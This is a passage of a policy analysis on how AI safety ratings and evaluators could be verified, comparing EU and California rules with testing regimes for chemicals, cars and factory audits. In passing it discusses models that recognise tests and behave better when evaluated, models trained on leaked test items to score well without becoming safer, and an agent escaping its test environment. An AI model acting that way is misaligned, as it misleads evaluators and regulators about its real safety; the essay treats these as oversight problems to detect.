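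California's SB 53 relies more on publication. A frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

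A developer can redact a published report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe and justify what it removed, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. This retention requirement applies to the report but not to the logs the developer used to write it.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe the approach as trusting companies to manage risks and disclose their evidence, while government bodies verify what they claim. They consider SB 53 a critical first step, but say California must strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem" and ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. One member of the writing group has since joined Anthropic, and another the Office of Emergency Services. Their point about evaluation still seems right, because an official who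 has only a summary can check whether it is consistent but not whether the scorer missed half of the unsafe answers.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 would have required developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for a third party to repeat the testing procedure, and to keep those records for as long as the model was in use, plus five years. Later amendments replaced most of the bill with text modelled on SB 53.

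Josephine Schwab, a policy researcher, criticises the amended Act in *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*. Large developers must describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk, but they don't have to use any, and nothing an assessor produces has to reach a regulator. She also points out that developers violate the Act if they break their own safety frameworks, which gives them a reason to promise little. A developer that lost some of its test logs would risk a penalty only if it had promised to keep them.

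| Duty or power | Who sees the data | Logs | Discarded runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act documentation | AI Office and national authorities, on request | Not expressly | Not expressly |
| Code of Practice model report | AI Office | At least five samples per evaluation | Not expressly |
| Article 91 request | Commission | If the Commission asks and they exist | If the Commission asks and they exist |
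| Article 92 test | Commission and its appointed experts | The Commission's own | The Commission's own |
| SB 53 transparency report | Public, after redactions | No | No |
| RAISE Act disclosures | Public | No | No |

### The case against publishing everything

Publishing all the logs would let anyone check a rating. The three main arguments against it each apply to a different part of the data.

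The first concerns the test items. Published requests can end up in a model's training data, as SWE-bench Verified's problems did, or a developer can deliberately train a model on them. The model could then learn to refuse the 1,000 requests in the constructed rating while still answering reworded versions. It would score 100% but be about as likely as before to help someone who wanted to do harm.

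Esposito and Zhang model this as a loss of *validity*, meaning how well a test distinguishes better models from worse ones. In simplified form:

validity next year = (1 − δ) × validity this year + renewal

Here δ is the share of validity that the test loses in a year, and renewal is the validity its owner adds each year by writing new items. If both stay constant, validity settles at renewal divided by δ. Suppose a private test loses 20% of its validity a year, a published one loses 60%, and new items add 20 points a year to either. The private test can stay at 100 indefinitely, while the published one falls towards 33. To keep the published test at 100, its owner would have to add 60 points a year.

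These rates are invented, and Esposito and Zhang assume that publication speeds up the loss but don't measure by how much. They offer some evidence that good items are expensive. On a platform that hires professionals for AI training and evaluation, people doing the hardest tasks earned 35–50% more per hour than in their main jobs.

The second argument is that people could misuse published logs. The logs of a good safety test contain harmful answers and the wording that produced them. A better evaluator obtains more of these answers, so its logs are more dangerous to publish. In the constructed example, the second evaluator got unsafe answers to 200 of 900 requests. Publishing that log would give everyone 200 methods that work, at least until the developer blocked them.

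Finally, logs can contain trade secrets. A developer's records may describe unreleased models or how its safeguards work, and a competitor could use long transcripts of a better model to train its own. Evaluators have trade secrets too, since a company that sells tests would lose business if its customers could download them.

None of these arguments justifies hiding how many runs there were, how many attempts the rater made at each request, which harness it used, how often its scorer disagreed with human reviewers, or who paid. A rater could publish all of this without releasing any of its requests. Developers could exploit some of it. For example, if they know that a rater asks only once and in plain words, they can train their models to refuse plainly worded requests. Esposito and Zhang leave this out of their model because they assume that openness about procedures can only improve a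 test. But a stronger test is a better response to such gaming than secrecy, and the rater's readers need to know how weak the current test is.

### Private test sets

The simplest compromise is for the rater to publish its method and keep the test items private, as MLCommons does with AILuminate, but outsiders then can't find flawed items. Esposito and Zhang warn that a private benchmark with opaque governance is vulnerable to influence from the companies whose models it tests. They recommend that the benchmark's owner disclose how it selects item writers, how it checks for leaks, and when it last updated the items.

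A rater can also publish items when it retires them. If the rater in the constructed example replaced a random fifth of its requests every year, the first 200 it released would include about 20 garbled ones, enough for readers to see that the test had a problem. But the model would have kept its A for a year, which is a long time for a grade on an AI model.

Private items are also less private than they seem, because the evaluator normally has to send them to the developer's servers, where the developer could save them and train on them. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports one developer's statement that it neither logs nor retains outside evaluators' inputs and outputs, which protects the evaluators' intellectual property, although the developer and evaluators share prompts and answers where both have agreed to it. When the Commission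 tests a model, it can require the developer to switch off any logging that would record the Commission's access.

Keeping the content of an evaluator's requests out of the developer's log protects a private test, but it leaves the evaluator with the only full record, so nobody can use the developer's log to find runs that the evaluator didn't report. A rule that protects private tests in this way should also require the evaluator to keep a complete log. The developer could still record the number of requests.

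### Access for regulators and researchers

Giving all the logs to a regulator in confidence avoids most of the damage from publication. The regulator could work out that the constructed rating should be a B, but the public would not learn this unless the regulator disclosed it. Doctors similarly heard little about the failed antidepressant trials whose results the FDA held. A regulator could at least publish the share of items it found broken and the scorer's error rate without revealing any of the requests.

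Regulators also need people who can read the logs. At one minute per answer, rereading the answers behind the constructed rating would take about 17 hours. The transcript of an agent that worked for hours can take half an hour to review, so reviewing a thousand of them would take 500 hours. Storing many developers' logs in one place also makes them a target for theft, especially if they contain working attacks.

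Outside researchers could read some of the evaluation data under controlled conditions. EU law already allows similar access for a different purpose. When the Commission accuses a developer of breaking the AI Act, the developer's outside lawyers and technical experts can inspect unredacted documents from the case. The Commission approves the terms, limits the number of people, and can require them to read some or all of the documents at its premises. They may use what they read only for that case and may not pass it on.

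A similar reading room would let researchers check a rating independently without the items being released. But only a few approved people could take part, and readers would have to trust findings they couldn't reproduce. The value of these checks would depend heavily on who approved the researchers and the text they published. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR accepted terms that required OpenAI to approve the text. The same terms in a reading room would give the developer a veto over criticism. Schwab would not let confidentiality agreements keep an assessor's findings from regulators, and the same rule would make sense for a reading room.

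### Sampled transcripts

Taking a random sample of transcripts can reduce how much a rater or regulator has to read and how much sensitive material is shared. Someone other than the developer has to draw the sample or be able to verify that it was random. Otherwise, the developer could pick its best transcripts.

A random sample of transcripts can reveal common faults but is likely to miss rare ones. If a tenth of the requests in 1,000 transcripts were garbled, a sample of 100 would almost certainly reveal the problem. But if an agent broke out of its test environment in one of the 1,000 runs, the sample would have only a 10% chance of including that run. Developers should therefore also have to hand over every transcript in which they or their monitoring software detected rare and dangerous behaviour, although this would still leave out the cases that nobody detected.

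Publishing samples is safer than publishing complete logs, since a rater could release 20 requests and write 20 new ones to replace them. The rater would have to leave out or obscure the most harmful answers, and readers would need to know how many it had changed.

### Advance registration and retention

A log of one test, whether complete or sampled, would not show that the developer had also tested four other variants. Advance registration could reveal them if the developer had to list each variant and test before running it, as drug companies do with clinical trials. The register would not have to contain the test requests. A rater could instead publish a *cryptographic hash* of them, a short code computed from the text that changes if anyone alters a single character. The hash would not reveal the requests, but the rater could later use it to prove to an auditor that it had not replaced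 requests that produced inconvenient answers.

Registration suits formal tests better than exploratory ones. A tester looking for new ways around a model's safeguards may change approach every few minutes, and requiring a new entry each time would either slow the work or make the register too long for anyone to read. Evaluators could instead register a period of exploratory testing with its purpose and budget, then report all the runs together. A developer could still leave its early trials off the register, and a regulator might then learn of them only from an employee. The AI Office's whistleblower tool, which Verdict mentions, could therefore do more to bring discarded runs to light than any formal duty to report them.

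Data from a chat test costs little to store, since a thousand 500-word answers take up only a few megabytes. Agent transcripts can be far larger, and some contain personal data or dangerous information that becomes a greater liability the longer a company holds it. With a fixed retention period, evaluators would know when they could safely delete their logs.

Five years is a sensible minimum for developers to keep their logs, with a duty to keep them longer once an investigation has begun. The EU rules on ESG ratings and financial benchmarks use the same period, and it matches the time limit for fines under the AI Act. Under the European Commission's implementing rules, the Commission can fine a developer up to five years after an infringement, or after a continuing infringement ends. A request for information restarts the five years, though the Commission must normally impose the fine within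 ten. If a developer deleted its logs after two years, the Commission could still fine it in the fourth year but might have lost the evidence.

### What complete logs leave out

Suppose a regulator obtains all the records: the 1,000 requests, the answers, the scoring decisions, the results for all five variants and the payment records. It can correct the score to 91.1%, see how the developer chose the variant it submitted, and establish who paid. It still can't calculate the 77.8% that the second evaluator found by rewording requests and trying again after refusals, because the logs only contain answers to requests that the rater sent.

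Evaluation logs can show how little the rater tried. If the rater made only one attempt at each request, in plain words, a regulator could reasonably treat the result as an upper limit on the model's safety. The regulator could learn more from the logs of a longer test. Suppose an evaluator made ten attempts at each of the 900 sound requests, and the number of requests with at least one unsafe answer rose from 80 after the first attempt to 150 after the fifth and 190 after the tenth. The count was still rising when the test ended, so more attempts would probably have raised it further. If it had stayed at 150 from the fifth attempt onwards, the regulator could be more confident that further attacks of this kind would add few requests to the count, but a different kind might still succeed.

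Measuring what the rater's logs don't show requires a new test, which the Commission can arrange under Article 92 for models that the AI Act covers. A rule that gave the Commission only the logs would let a model keep a B when a more determined evaluator would have given it a C.

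## Rules for testers in other sectors

A new test can measure what the old logs leave out, but its result depends on who runs it, how carefully, and for whom. Governments and industries in other sectors have tried four ways to make testers reliable. They have set rules for how laboratories work, checked products outside the official test, left testing to a body that buys the products it tests, and changed who chooses and pays the tester.

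### A laboratory that invented its data

In the early 1970s, Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT) of Illinois was the largest private testing laboratory in the United States. It conducted about 22,000 toxicology studies, between 35% and 40% of all those done by private US laboratories, according to *“Ashamed” to Put His Name to It* (Rosner and Markowitz, 2023). Federal agencies relied on studies like these because they couldn't test every new chemical themselves.

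IBT's largest customer, the chemical company Monsanto, hired it in 1969 to feed rats PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals, for two years and look for harm. Philip Smith, a laboratory assistant, later testified that wild rats got into the room and chewed the feet of the caged rats. Some dead animals decomposed too much for anyone to examine their tissue. Smith also said he watched his supervisor, Paul Wright, make up body weights for periods when nobody had weighed the rats.

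Monsanto also influenced how IBT worded its findings. In 1975 IBT sent the company a draft that called one of Monsanto's PCB products "slightly tumorigenic". A Monsanto manager asked for "does not appear to be carcinogenic" instead, and IBT agreed. Wright, who had come to IBT from Monsanto, had returned to Monsanto by then.

In 1976, the FDA noticed inconsistent data in an IBT study. In 1983, a federal court convicted Wright and two former IBT colleagues of fraud in a case about another Monsanto chemical, an antibacterial used in soap. Rosner and Markowitz have been expert witnesses in lawsuits against Monsanto, so they aren't neutral, but they quote internal company documents at length.

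### What laboratories must do now

The FDA responded with the Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) regulations, which took effect in June 1979. The FDA's *Part I* describes their purpose as assuring the quality and integrity of safety data. A laboratory must write a protocol before a study begins, name one person responsible for the study, record every departure from the protocol and keep the raw data. A quality assurance unit, separate from the people doing the study, inspects the work. The FDA also visits laboratories and audits their data, and its inspectors can ask for original records, such as the record of a rat's weight.

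Accreditation applies the same idea more broadly. ISO/IEC 17025 is an international standard for laboratories that test anything from drinking water to toys. An accreditation body sends specialists to watch the staff work, then lists the particular tests the laboratory is competent to do. The laboratory must estimate the uncertainty of its measurements and compare its results with those of other laboratories, often through *proficiency testing*, in which several laboratories measure identical samples.

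A proficiency test could work well for AI raters. Suppose an accreditation body sends each rater 200 model answers, 40 of which experts have already agreed are unsafe. The scorer in the constructed rating misses half of the unsafe answers, so it would flag about 20 of the 40. The accreditation body would discover the fault before the rater had graded anybody, without needing to see any developer's logs.

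### A well-run test of the wrong thing

A laboratory can follow its protocol perfectly and still learn nothing useful. Suppose it tests a hormone-mimicking chemical on a strain of rat that barely responds to hormones. It weighs every animal, keeps every record and correctly reports that it saw no effect. An inspector would find no violation, because the fault is in the choice of rat.

Scientists have argued about this for years in the case of bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical used in plastics and food packaging. Myers, vom Saal and colleagues (2009), in *Good Laboratory Practices*, accept that the GLP rules were meant to set record-keeping standards and so make fraud in contract laboratories less likely, but they object to treating GLP as a sign of good science. They argued elsewhere that it specifies nothing about how well a study is designed, how sensitive its measurements are or whether its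 methods are out of date.

*Basic Exploratory Research versus Guideline-Compliant Studies Used for Hazard Evaluation* answers that GLP does require laboratories to verify the study design and use appropriate statistics, and that ordinary academic research faces no comparable inspections or penalties. In *Good Laboratory Practices and Safety Assessments* (2009), Becker, Janus and colleagues, who work for trade associations in the chemical, oil and consumer goods industries, call GLP indispensable. They also want all raw data to be available for independent review, which few of GLP's critics would oppose.

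The dispute matters because regulators used GLP to decide which evidence to count. According to *Biomonitoring Studies Should Be Used by Regulatory Agencies to Assess Human Exposure*, the European and American food regulators relied on a few GLP studies of BPA and set aside nearly 1,000 others. In *Good Laboratory Practices Are Not Synonymous with Good Scientific Practices*, vom Saal and Myers (2010) contrast the industry-funded studies, none of which found effects at low doses, with more than 200 government-funded animal studies that did. Vom Saal and Myers are parties to the dispute, and a count of studies doesn't show which ones were sound. Experts still disagree. In 2023 the European Food Safety Authority cut its tolerable daily intake of BPA by a factor of 20,000, and Germany's risk assessment institute proposed a limit 1,000 times higher than the Authority's new one.

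Accreditation requires a little more than GLP. A laboratory that invents its own method must show that the method suits its purpose, but one that uses an established standard method mainly has to show that it can perform it properly. An accredited AI rater could therefore send each harmful request once, in plain words, document everything, and report 91.1% where a more determined evaluator would find 77.8%. If regulators counted only results from accredited raters, they would have to ignore the more determined evaluator unless it was accredited too, and they could not use the LessWrong audit of SWE-bench Pro.

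### Cars that recognised the test

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed the official emissions test because their software detected when they were being tested. In the US test, the car stands on rollers in a laboratory while a driver follows a fixed pattern of speeds. The US Environmental Protection Agency found that Volkswagen's software tracked the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. If these matched the test, the software ran the pollution controls fully. On the road, the car emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs.

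Researchers at West Virginia University uncovered the problem in 2013 and 2014 by driving the cars with portable instruments attached to the exhaust. The non-profit International Council on Clean Transportation had commissioned the work. A Volkswagen Jetta's emissions were 15 to 35 times the US limit and a Passat's were 5 to 20 times the limit, although both models had passed the official test. A BMW in the same study mostly stayed within the limit, so the instruments and routes evidently did not cause the high readings.

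For more than a year, Volkswagen blamed the measurements on technical problems. It recalled cars for a software update, but their emissions were still too high. The suspicious results alone gave regulators little leverage. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, only after regulators had refused to approve its 2016 diesels. About 11 million cars worldwide had the deceptive software.

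The European Union had tested cars on an equally predictable cycle, about 20 minutes long. From September 2017 it added a road test for new types of car. The car is fitted with portable instruments and driven for 90 to 120 minutes in ordinary traffic, through towns and on country roads and motorways. The law at first allowed cars to emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road, and later lowered that multiple.

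*Regulation 2018/858*, which has applied since September 2020, requires checks on vehicles already on the EU market because they may not match the version that was approved. Each member state must test at least one vehicle for every 40,000 newly registered there in the previous year, with a minimum of five. A country with two million registrations must carry out 50 tests, and at least a fifth of them must concern emissions. The European Commission can also test vehicles at its own expense, order recalls across the EU and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per non-compliant vehicle. The last two powers matter because one country's approval is valid in all the others, and a national authority may be reluctant to punish a large local employer.

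Road tests still cover only certain temperatures, altitudes and driving styles, and a manufacturer can design a car for those conditions. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice considered Volkswagen software that kept emissions within the legal limit only between 15°C and 33°C and below 1,000 metres. Tests usually take place in mild weather, so a car could pass without the software having to recognise a test. The court ruled that the software was a *defeat device*, the legal term for a design that weakens pollution controls in normal use.

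### Where a model differs from a Volkswagen

A model that notices it is being tested and behaves better poses a similar problem for evaluators, who could try a similar remedy by comparing its behaviour in the test with its behaviour elsewhere. Engineers at Volkswagen wrote the software, investigators could find it in the cars' computers, and prosecutors could charge the people responsible. But a model may learn to recognise tests during training without anyone intending it or writing code that an investigator could find. This could happen because it has read about safety tests or because its developer rewarded good behaviour in situations that resemble them.

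A ban on defeat devices for AI would apply to a developer that deliberately trained its model to spot evaluations, but not to one whose model learned to do so by accident, perhaps without the developer knowing. A rule that made the developer responsible for the gap between tested and real behaviour, whatever its cause, would cover both cases, but someone would have to measure the gap.

Checking an AI model in real use is harder than fixing an instrument to a car's exhaust pipe. Suppose the model in the constructed rating gives unsafe answers to 9% of the sound requests in the test and 20% of the harmful requests that real users send. The model may have recognised the test, but the users may also have been more persistent than the rater or asked for different things. The Jetta's emissions were so far above the limit that driving style couldn't explain them, whereas any of these factors could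 explain a difference between 9% and 20%.

An evaluator without the developer's records of real use could imitate real users by sending its requests from many ordinary accounts over many weeks. Like a surprise check on a car taken from the street, this would make the test harder to recognise. It would also catch a developer that had submitted the best of five variants for testing and released a different one. A capable model might still notice that a request was artificial, though. Volkswagen's software could be fooled by an ordinary drive because it checked only a handful of sensor readings.

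### Crash tests on cars from the showroom

Crash-test ratings avoid a lot of these difficulties because the tester buys the product. The US government's road safety agency has published crash results since the late 1970s. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, buys most of the cars it tests from dealers, so manufacturers can't send it specially strengthened ones. Insurers have their own interest in the results, but because they pay for injuries, they benefit from cars that protect people. In Europe, the consumer programme Euro NCAP lets manufacturers pay for a test but chooses which individual car to test.

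Carmakers know the crash test in advance and design for it. From 1995, IIHS drove cars into a barrier that covered 40% of the front, on the driver's side. Over the following years, nearly all new cars came to earn the top grade, "good". But in a 2009 study of cars with good ratings, IIHS found that nearly a quarter of the frontal crashes that seriously injured or killed someone in the front seats involved only a small part of the car's front, as when a car clips a tree.

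In 2012 IIHS added a *small-overlap* test, in which a rigid barrier strikes the outer 25% of the front on the driver's side. The impact largely misses the main structure that absorbs energy. IIHS began with eleven midsize luxury and near-luxury cars:

| Small-overlap rating, 2012 | Cars |
|---|---|
| Good | 2 |
| Acceptable | 1 |
| Marginal | 4 |
| Poor | 4 |

Manufacturers then strengthened their cars, but some did so mainly on the side that IIHS tested. In 2016 IIHS crash-tested the passenger side of seven small SUVs that had good driver-side ratings. Only one performed well enough for a good rating. Another would have been rated poor, and its structure was visibly different on the two sides. IIHS began to rate passenger-side protection the following year.

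This story is rightly told as a warning about designing for the test, but a car designed for the small-overlap test also protects its driver better when it clips a tree, because the physics is the same. IIHS can check this against deaths on the road. It reports that drivers of cars rated good in the original frontal test are 46% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated poor. For the driver-side small-overlap test, the figure is 12%. A model trained on known test requests may not become safer on other requests, so an AI rater would need to change its requests much more often than IIHS changes its barriers.

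An AI rater can also buy the product it tests, through an ordinary subscription, but it doesn't own the model the way IIHS owns a car. The developer can alter the model on its servers the next day, or suspend an account that sends 1,000 harmful requests. A subscription also doesn't let the rater test the model without its outer filters, or test versions used only inside the company. A model that anyone can download is much more like a car.

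*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares how nine industries divide the work of testing products. In aviation, public bodies help design the audits, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies judge only the auditors. Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical AI evaluations, especially those that need access to a model's internals, and leave more of the tests that don't need such access to private evaluators. They think a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of employees for this. Their case studies don't measure which arrangement works better.

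### Auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to pay testers comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories that could pollute heavily have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who measured the factory's pollution and reported to the state regulator.

The auditors were already closely regulated on paper. Each team had to meet technical standards, renew its certification every two years, and audit at most 15 plants a year. An audit firm could keep a client for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could remove auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000 to carry out, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

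Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. They took 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly put about half of them under new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees.
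- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, called back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the researchers also ordered back-checks at some of the plants under the old rules, without warning their auditors. For airborne particles, the auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit and that 73% were just below it, at between 75% and 100% of the permitted level. The back-checks found only 19% in that range and 59% over the limit. Honest auditors would sometimes have found very clean or very dirty plants, so a regulator can sometimes detect invented readings from a cluster in the reported numbers alone, though it took the back-checks to prove it here.

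Across all the pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant. The new rules cut this by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the same year, and they reported more pollution where the new ones applied, so the improvement didn't come only from better auditors joining the scheme. Duflo and colleagues still found some false reporting under the new rules. Auditors placed 39% of the particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

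The plants under the new rules responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants under the old rules. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. The size of the average reduction depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old rules. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the reduction was 0.11 standard deviations.

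The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus began, which hints that the bonus mattered, but the researchers didn't assign it separately. They argue that the parts depend on each other. Higher fees alone might enrich dishonest auditors, and back-checks alone would leave an auditor with a reason to please the plant that might rehire it.

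Gujarat adopted random assignment statewide in 2015. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, software now picks the auditor so that neither the regulator nor the auditor can influence the choice, and plants pay a fixed fee. J-PAL is the researchers' own network and has a stake in the reform's success. India's national *Environment Audit Rules* of 2025 also provide for random assignment and bar auditors with personal or financial links to a project, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. Deccan Chronicle's *National Productivity Council To Act As Designated Agency For Environment Audit* reports that the council, a government body, will certify the auditors and monitor their performance. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that the national scheme still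 needs a central pool for the fees.

### A central pool for AI evaluators

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes something similar for AI. Developers would pay into a common fund, perhaps 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. The paper estimated this contribution at $10–50 million per company. An independent non-profit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. Evaluators would have to stop assessing a given developer after a set period.

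This would remove the central incentive in issuer-pays credit ratings, but its core matches only the first two parts of the Gujarat package. Back-checks would be harder to copy because there are so few AI ratings. If an auditor in Gujarat falsified reports on ten plants, and each report had an independent 20% chance of a back-check, the chance that at least one would be checked was 89%. At the same rate, an AI evaluator that produces three ratings a year would face a 49% chance. The fund would have to repeat a much larger share of the tests, perhaps all of those for the most capable models.

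Random assignment also needs a pool of competent evaluators. In the experiment's first year, 42 audit firms worked in the sample, and more of them wanted to join the new scheme than it could use. If only two or three AI evaluators can test a model for a particular danger, a random draw gives them little independence from the developer. The Gujarat plants cut their pollution because the regulator punished violations. It had disconnected the water or electricity of about a tenth of them in the year before the study. More accurate AI ratings might change developers' behaviour much less if a bad rating had no consequences.

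### The constructed rating under the four approaches

Each approach would catch a different set of faults in the rating that gave a model an A:

| Fault | Laboratory rules and accreditation | Checks in ordinary use | Tester buys the product | Assigned auditor with back-checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken test items | Yes, if the rater must validate its requests | No | No | Yes, if the back-checker reads the requests |
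| Faulty scoring | Yes, through proficiency tests | No | No | Yes |
| Weak elicitation | No | In part, if real users try harder | No | Only if the back-checker tries harder |
| Selective reporting | Only for runs inside the laboratory | Yes, for the released model | Yes, for the released model | Only if the back-check uses the released model |
| Evaluation awareness | No | In part | In part, if the test looks like ordinary use | No |
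| Poor construct validity | Rarely | In part | Only when the tester adds a better test | No |
| Conflict of interest | In part, since the customer still pays | No | Yes | Yes |

The entry for weak elicitation in the last column depends on the purpose of the back-check. The engineering colleges in Gujarat measured the same pollutants at the same places as the auditors because they were checking the auditors' honesty. An AI back-checker who repeated the rater's method and scored the answers correctly would find about 80 unsafe ones, while a more determined evaluator found 200. It would be unfair to cut the rater's pay for missing the other 120 if the rater had followed the method it was hired to use. The bonus should therefore depend on the repeated test, and the fund should pay separately for the harder test and publish both results.

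## Laws and proposals for AI evaluators

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors. AB 1405 creates a compulsory registry for them. SB 813 creates a voluntary title, *independent verification organization* (IVO), for auditors with demonstrated expertise in AI risk. According to Mondaq, California is the first state to regulate who may conduct AI audits. Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor, and most existing safety ratings fall outside both.

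### What a registered auditor must do

From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a *covered AI audit* without registering with California's Government Operations Agency. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), applicants must list the state laws they audit against, any accreditations they hold, the standards they apply and their grounds for claiming their methods are accurate. They don't have to pass an exam or a proficiency test. Registered auditors must assign competent staff, but the agency would probably learn of a failure to do so only after a complaint.

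After an audit, the auditor must give the developer a signed report with the scope, the results, the evidence behind them and, where appropriate, a remedy for each deficiency. The report must also describe any important gaps in the auditor's access to information or systems. This is a good rule because a clean report means much less if the developer refused to show the auditor its failed tests. But the auditor doesn't have to publish the report or send it to the state, so the developer may be its only reader.

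Auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, twice as long as EU law requires of ESG raters. The duty covers whatever is needed to demonstrate the basis of the results. An auditor could argue that this excludes runs it discarded. The duty also doesn't cover the developer's own records.

The independence rules bar an auditor from evaluating its own work, or from auditing a company if the auditor has an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its judgement. Reasonable pay for the audit doesn't count. An auditor also can't assign anyone to an audit who had material responsibility for its subject at the audited company within the previous 12 months.

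Earlier drafts of the law would have barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after an audit. The enacted law bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit, so an auditor could join the developer as soon as the audit ends. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's existing rules on independence and reporting instead.

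### What the IVO title adds

An auditor that wants to become an IVO must show the agency its qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use. Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider whether the applicant has enough technical expertise and can manage conflicts of interest. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing IVOs on grounds that include misleading applications, poor documentation and cybersecurity lapses.

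IVOs must send the agency and the legislature an annual report that summarises their standards and methods and lists relevant changes in their governance or funding. The report doesn't have to include any audit results.

An IVO may accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses, but the payment can't depend on the result. This rule prevents only the most direct form of influence. Suppose an auditor charges a developer $1 million a year, and the developer will hire it for another four years if it likes the first report. This seems to comply with the rule, because each year's fee is the same whatever the auditor concludes, but $4 million of future income depends on the first result. Credit rating agencies had the same incentive to please repeat customers.

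The law gives developers one reason to get an audit voluntarily. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an auditor followed a standard identified under SB 813 is relevant but not conclusive evidence. Mondaq suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor, but notes that the exact meaning is unclear.

An audit could also help the person suing. If an auditor had described a deficiency and a reasonable way to fix it, and the developer had done nothing, the report would damage the developer's defense. A developer's lawyers may therefore prefer a narrow audit that is unlikely to find anything. The judge or jury would have to look at what the auditor tested, because an audit that tried each harmful request once would be weak evidence about an injury that began with the fifth attempt at a request.

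### Which evaluations count as covered audits

Both laws define a covered AI audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs in order to comply with state law. This ties the term to legal compliance, and an evaluator can learn a great deal about a model's safety without checking compliance with anything. The answers below follow from the wording alone:

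| Activity | Covered AI audit? |
|---|---|
| A developer hires a firm to check that it follows the safety framework SB 53 requires | Yes |
| A companion chatbot's operator hires a firm to check the suicide-prevention protocol that California requires | Yes |
| A developer pays a rater to send its model 1,000 harmful requests | Probably not, unless a legally required control depends on the test |
| The Future of Life Institute grades nine companies without a commission | Almost certainly not |
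| SaferAI scores companies' safety frameworks without a commission | Probably not |

The Future of Life Institute falls outside AB 1405 for two reasons. The bill defines an AI auditor as somebody who assesses a system on behalf of a third party, and nobody commissions the institute's index. The index also grades much that California law doesn't require, such as whether a company endorsed a statement on superintelligence.

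SaferAI faces more legal risk because it scores the type of document that SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow. The ban on unregistered audits applies to any "person", and the definition of a covered audit doesn't itself mention a third party. A developer with a low score could therefore argue that SaferAI had conducted an illegal audit.

I expect that argument to fail. SaferAI compares the documents with good practice, not with California law, and the rest of AB 1405 is written for assessments in which a client receives a report. A ban on unsolicited criticism would also face a serious First Amendment challenge. But a small non-profit might have to pay lawyers to establish this. The agency can adopt regulations, and it could remove the risk with a one-sentence exemption for assessments that nobody commissioned.

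Although the developer paid the rater in the constructed example, the rater would probably not need to register either, because it tested whether a chatbot refuses harmful requests, not whether the developer has the controls that state law requires.

### The safety standard that disappeared

SB 813 was originally broader. *SB 813* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 1 July, describes a bill that would have created a seven-member commission to write two kinds of standard. A *minimum compliance standard* would have covered what state law requires. An *advanced safety standard* would have identified systems that substantially exceeded those requirements and achieved demonstrable results. An assessment against either standard would have been a covered audit.

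The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people couldn't have enough expertise to judge standards for fields as different as health care and cybersecurity. TechNet, a technology trade association, feared that California's definition of advanced safety would conflict with other states' definitions. The bill no longer included the commission or either standard by 30 August, when the state Senate accepted the Assembly's amendments by 37 votes to none. Under the final law, the Government Operations Agency writes criteria for auditors instead.

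The change left a gap between the two laws. IVOs specialize in assessing risk, but a covered audit concerns compliance, and SB 813 lets an IVO register without conducting compliance audits. An IVO that assesses a model's risks for a developer may therefore fall outside AB 1405's reporting and ten-year retention rules for that job. Under the July draft, the same assessment could have been a covered audit if it followed an advanced safety standard.

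### When the rules start

Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom brought some of their deadlines forward. Mondaq gives two different dates for the opening of the auditor registry, 1 May and 1 December 2027. The text of the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) resolves the conflict:

| Step | Deadline in the laws | Deadline in the order |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the criteria for IVOs | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 |
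| Open the auditor registry | 1 January 2029 | 1 December 2027 |
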